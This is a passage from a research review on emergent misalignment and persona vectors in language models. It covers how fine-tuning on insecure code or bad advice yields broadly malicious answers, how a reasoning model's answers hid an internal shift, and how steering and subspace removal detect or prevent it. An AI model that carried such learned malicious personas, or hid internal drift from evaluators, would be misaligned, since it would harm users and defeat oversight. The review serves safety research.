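shift = (mean activation after − mean activation before) · v

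Across many fine-tuned models, the shift correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with the trait's score in the models' answers.

These correlations don't show that each trait moved separately. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that negative traits tended to move together, so the evil vector may partly track a general decline.

A similar calculation can flag training data in advance. For each question in a dataset, Chen and colleagues compared the activations for the dataset's answer with those for the answer the model would have given itself:

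projection difference = average of [a(question, dataset's answer) − a(question, model's own answer)] · v

Suppose the dataset's answers have an average projection of 5 onto the evil vector, and the model's own answers to the same questions average 1. The difference of 4 means that training on the dataset will probably make the model more evil. The comparison is needed because some questions, such as ones about war crimes, may produce high projections whoever answers them. The drawback is that the model has to generate an answer to every question.

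*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another geometric filter, which removed the half of a dataset of secure and insecure code closest to toxic features. Misaligned answers from Gemma 2 2B fell from 87 to 57. The total number of answers is unknown, so these counts can't be converted into rates.

### When the answers hide the shift

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested whether internal trait readings and behaviour change together. He fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful from none to all. In Llama 3.1 8B, the readings and the answers changed together as that share grew.

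In Qwen3.5 9B, which reasons before it answers, the internal readings also moved steadily as the share of harmful advice in the training data rose. But its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and they changed clearly only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned model's answers shifted steadily too, so the internal readings had detected a real change that ordinary testing missed.

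The model's reasoning only partly explains its better answers, because filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text also appeared to hide some of the shift, about half as much as real reasoning did. Kaplan is less certain of this estimate.

### Adding the vector during training

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventing unwanted shifts by adding the vector for the unwanted trait to the activations during training, then stopping afterwards. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this independently by training Qwen2.5 7B on evil answers. On moderately evil data, the model's evil score reached 34.3 out of 100 without the vector and 1.3 with it. On intensely evil data, the scores were 91.7 and 33.3.

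A simple calculation shows how adding an evil vector during training can make a model less evil. Let h be the model's own projection onto the vector, and ε the amount researchers add. Suppose the model predicts the training answers best when h + ε is 5, with an error of (h + ε − 5)². Training then pushes h in proportion to 5 − h − ε. Starting from h = 0, this expression equals 5 without the added vector, 3 with ε = 2, and −3 with ε = 8. In the last case the added vector overshoots 5, so training lowers h below its starting value and the model itself becomes less evil.

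Grant and colleagues measured such a reversal in the gradient, which determines how training changes the activations. Adding the vector switched the gradient from pushing towards evil to pushing away from it. The same reversal occurred for five other traits in Qwen and for evil in three other models. It also fits their finding that further training an already evil model on evil data left its evil score 61 points lower with the vector than without it.

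At protective strengths, the vector could make the model worse at predicting the training answers. The common explanation, that the vector supplies the change the model would otherwise learn from the data, implies that predictions should improve. Overshooting accounts for the worse predictions, since the error in the example is 25 without the vector and 36 with ε = 11. But it doesn't fully explain the protection, because removing the gradient's component along the evil vector weakened the protection without eliminating it.

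The vector's direction matters, because a random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score in place and a sycophancy vector left 95%. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the model learned to be evil only when an unusual vector was present.

Using a vector to prevent a model from learning evil behavior can also stop it from learning other features of the training data. When the evil training answers were in capital letters, a model trained without the vector used capitals in 99.4% of its text. The vector cut the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, but it also cut the use of capitals to 50.8%. Stronger vectors nearly eliminated the evil behavior but also kept the model from learning to use capitals.

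The training objective may matter too. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and measured its narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. It found almost no measurable drift with ORPO, a preference method, or with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Most shifts under the other objectives were also within the margin of error at small and medium amounts of training, so the comparison provides little evidence about training on harmful data.

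### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Nadaf, this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, so the code alone couldn't explain it.

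In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects produced broad misalignment. It also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

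### A shared direction

If different kinds of bad data activate the same persona, fine-tuning on each kind should shift a model's activations in similar directions. Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets and computed the average change in each model's activations. According to Nadaf, the cosine similarities between these changes were above 0.8 in all but four layers.

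Removing one such direction at every layer reduced the share of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. So the direction contributes to the behaviour and isn't specific to one dataset. But all the models began as copies of the same model. Soligo and colleagues also computed the direction after misaligned training, so the experiment can't show that it was already associated with bad characters before then.

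### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for directions that existed before fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary pre-training text. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active after misaligned fine-tuning, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

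The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. This result is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature for its increased activity in many of the same models.

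The feature is more impressive as an early warning of misalignment. It became substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the measured misalignment rate was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

However, no single evil direction explains all of the misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Fine-tuning on different datasets activated different combinations of features, and none of the resulting patterns of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

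### A subspace that exists before training

Nadaf's experiment is a stronger test of whether the structure existed beforehand, because he identified it before fine-tuning any model to be misaligned. He used Qwen2.5 14B and covered medicine, finance, sport and code. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. He then ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, its wording can't explain the difference in activations.

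For each subject, Nadaf reduced these differences to the four perpendicular directions that captured most of them. Together they span a four-dimensional subspace. If one subject's directions are a₁ to a₄ and another's are b₁ to b₄, all of length 1, the overlap is

overlap = (1/4) Σ (aᵢ · bⱼ)²

where the sum covers all 16 pairs. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 4/5120, or 0.00078, for random ones in the model's 5,120 dimensions. The measured average was 0.513, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 45 degrees.

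That is 657 times the chance level, but chance is too low a baseline because activations don't vary equally in all 5,120 dimensions, and the prompts for every subject contrasted reckless speakers with careful ones. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.801. A more informative comparison is between the parts of the persona and style subspaces that are common to all four subjects, which had an overlap of only 0.182. The persona structure is therefore mostly separate from style, though still related to it.

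Nadaf then changed the activations or the training signal and measured the share of misaligned answers.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout training | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal; 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Remove it from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |
| Add it to the original model | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector of equal length |

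The first row covers 2,100 answers from three training runs. The subspace overlaps with the Assistant Axis, but removing only the part perpendicular to that axis still prevented all misalignment.

Adding the subspace shows that a structure already in the model is enough to produce misaligned answers. The removal result is harder to interpret because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, with its score for giving such advice falling from 0.902 to 0.000. Removal may have taken away the ability to portray any bad character, rather than just preventing the bad advice from generalizing. The random subspace is also a weak control, since it probably carried much less of the model's normal activity.

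The timing of the removal also matters. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that had become misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. In one case, removing a direction that Soligo and colleagues extracted from misaligned models eliminated nearly all the misalignment. The experiments used different models and questions, but the contrast suggests that fine-tuning may add or strengthen routes to misalignment that the original subspace doesn't include.

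Subtracting a direction is different from removing it. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, though each condition had only one training run. The earlier calculation predicts this increase, because the push towards evil grows from 5 to 8 when ε = −3.

### Does the model infer who is writing?

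Nadaf interprets the subspace as the model's estimate of who the author is. On this view, competent but harmful advice is evidence of a bad author, and the model changes its estimate for every topic at once.

He tested this by comparing the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as educational. The insecure version pushed the model more strongly towards misaligned answers in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared. A first step on harmless chat pushed harder in that direction than either. After training, the insecure-code models weren't more misaligned than the educational-code models (1.8–5.2% against 4.5–8.0%). The first step is therefore weak evidence for the author account.

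A second test spread a fixed amount of bad data over several subjects. If the model infers what kind of author wrote its training data, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad author than the same amount on one. The probability of misaligned answers rose slightly more than the subjects' separate effects predicted. Judged misalignment was 26.9% with four subjects and averaged 15.4% with one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

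All of this evidence comes from one 14-billion-parameter model that had already been instruction-tuned. The subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but it could have formed either in pre-training or in the training that created the Assistant. The early pre-training vectors from Moskvoretskii and colleagues still steered the finished model, but Nadaf notes that their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3.

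### Persona-model collapse

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. To test this, the researchers asked four models to play 100 personas and rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each. They compared the original models with versions trained on insecure or secure code.

The insecure versions gave more extreme ratings. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. Consistency, measured as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated ratings, fell by an average of 75% after insecure training and by 60% after secure training. So most of the loss in consistency wasn't specific to harmful data.

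General loss of ability doesn't explain the pattern in GPT-4o. The insecure version answered all 300 simple lookup questions correctly, and its score on a knowledge test didn't clearly decline.

The geometric evidence is weaker. In Qwen3 235B, the participation ratio of 1,000 persona activations fell by 10.5% at the final layer after insecure training, about 7 percentage points more than after secure training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. The model's coherence score also fell from 99 to 51 after insecure training and to 46 after secure training, so the lower participation ratio may reflect broader damage.

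The gaps between the personas' average ratings grew by 70% on average, so "collapse" does not mean that the personas became more alike. Gaps can grow this way when answers become more extreme. For example, two personas that used to answer 2 and 3 might now answer 0 and 5. Their answers to that question are then easier to tell apart but less nuanced.

### What each account predicts

| Question | Shift to another persona | Persona-model collapse |
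|---|---|---|
| What happens to other characters? | They can stay much as they were | They become cruder and less consistent |
| What happens to the persona space? | The Assistant moves, or all personas move together | Personas vary along fewer directions |
| Can an existing direction reproduce the effect? | Yes, for the Assistant's bad answers | Probably not the loss of consistency |
| Does brief training on good data undo it? | It should | It may restore good answers without restoring consistency |

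The steering results and the speed of recovery both fit the first account. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% with 35 training steps on secure code, using four examples per step. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Good behaviour must still have been easy to restore. But the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code, so the health advice may have suppressed broad misalignment without undoing what the model originally learned from insecure code.

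The questionnaire results are harder to explain by a shift alone. If every persona's activation moved by the same vector, the participation ratio wouldn't change. The misaligned Assistant also answered differently from a toxic character. Scores for care and fairness fell when the original models played toxic characters, but stayed high in most of the insecure versions.

The two changes can happen together. A more direct test would be to retrain a misaligned model on good data to restore its behavior, then repeat the questionnaire with its 100 personas. If the Assistant behaved well but the other characters remained inconsistent, the two effects would be separable.

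### Training a belief without misalignment

Fine-tuning on narrow data can have broad effects that aren't malicious. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set had about 343 reactions, written from the perspective of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites.

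The models then chose between six replies in situations written by clinicians. The share of replies that matched the trained belief rose 14 to 24 percentage points from a baseline of 16.7% on kinds of questions absent from training, such as how someone copes or explains an event. These models gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 9–17% for models trained on known harmful datasets.

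The training also affected answers outside the questionnaire. On factual questions that both versions could answer, models trained to believe they were incapable chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to believe they were capable.

Wu and colleagues divided each model's weight change into three parts:

weight change = shared part ± valence part + belief-specific part

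For example, suppose one weight changes by 5, 6 and 7 for the three negative beliefs and by 1, 2 and 3 for the positive ones. The shared part is the overall average, 4. The negative beliefs average 6 and the positive ones average 2, so the valence part is +2 for negative beliefs and −2 for positive ones. The first negative belief's specific part is −1, since 5 = 4 + 2 − 1.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained belief accounted for 51.1% of the choices with the right valence, where chance is 33.3%. Removing its specific part lowered this to 44.8%, while removing another belief's specific part lowered it only to 49.9%. So the specific part contains some of what distinguishes the belief, but not all of it. Wu and colleagues estimated the parts from other training runs, so the removal may have been incomplete.

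For each belief, adding a direction computed only from questions of the trained kind to the original model reproduced 30–60% of the shift on other kinds of question. One direction can therefore produce part of the effect, but because these directions came from trained models, the result doesn't show that they had a role before training.

The word "belief" may also be too strong. The researchers scored ready-made replies in the questionnaire without generating any text. When they subtracted the score each reply received after the prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the shift was therefore a preference for certain replies whatever the situation.

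### Content, format and the assistant role

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature analysis in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Aligned or misaligned fine-tuning shifted only 7–27% of sparse-autoencoder features, and a few of these accounted for most of the change. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while features for refusal and the Assistant's identity became less active.

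Steering with one feature made Gemma 3 27B misaligned in 62% of answers, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. But the size of a feature's shift didn't predict how well steering with it worked, and most of the features that shifted furthest had no obvious connection to alignment. Using a fixed dictionary also can't rule out that fine-tuning adds new directions, because it only shows existing features becoming more or less active.

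The researchers next searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful features and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers arranged them as answers to questions. Misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3 after fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents. New pairs based on random documents produced 4.0% under the same training settings, so the subject matter also contributed.

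Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning connects an existing persona to the assistant role, while a story about a villain may not. Wu and colleagues' results support this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained belief spread by 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts and 11.2 when they were worksheet examples. But the web experiment didn't separate the assistant role from the phrasing of model-written text. Human-written answers in a natural question-and-answer format would help distinguish the two.
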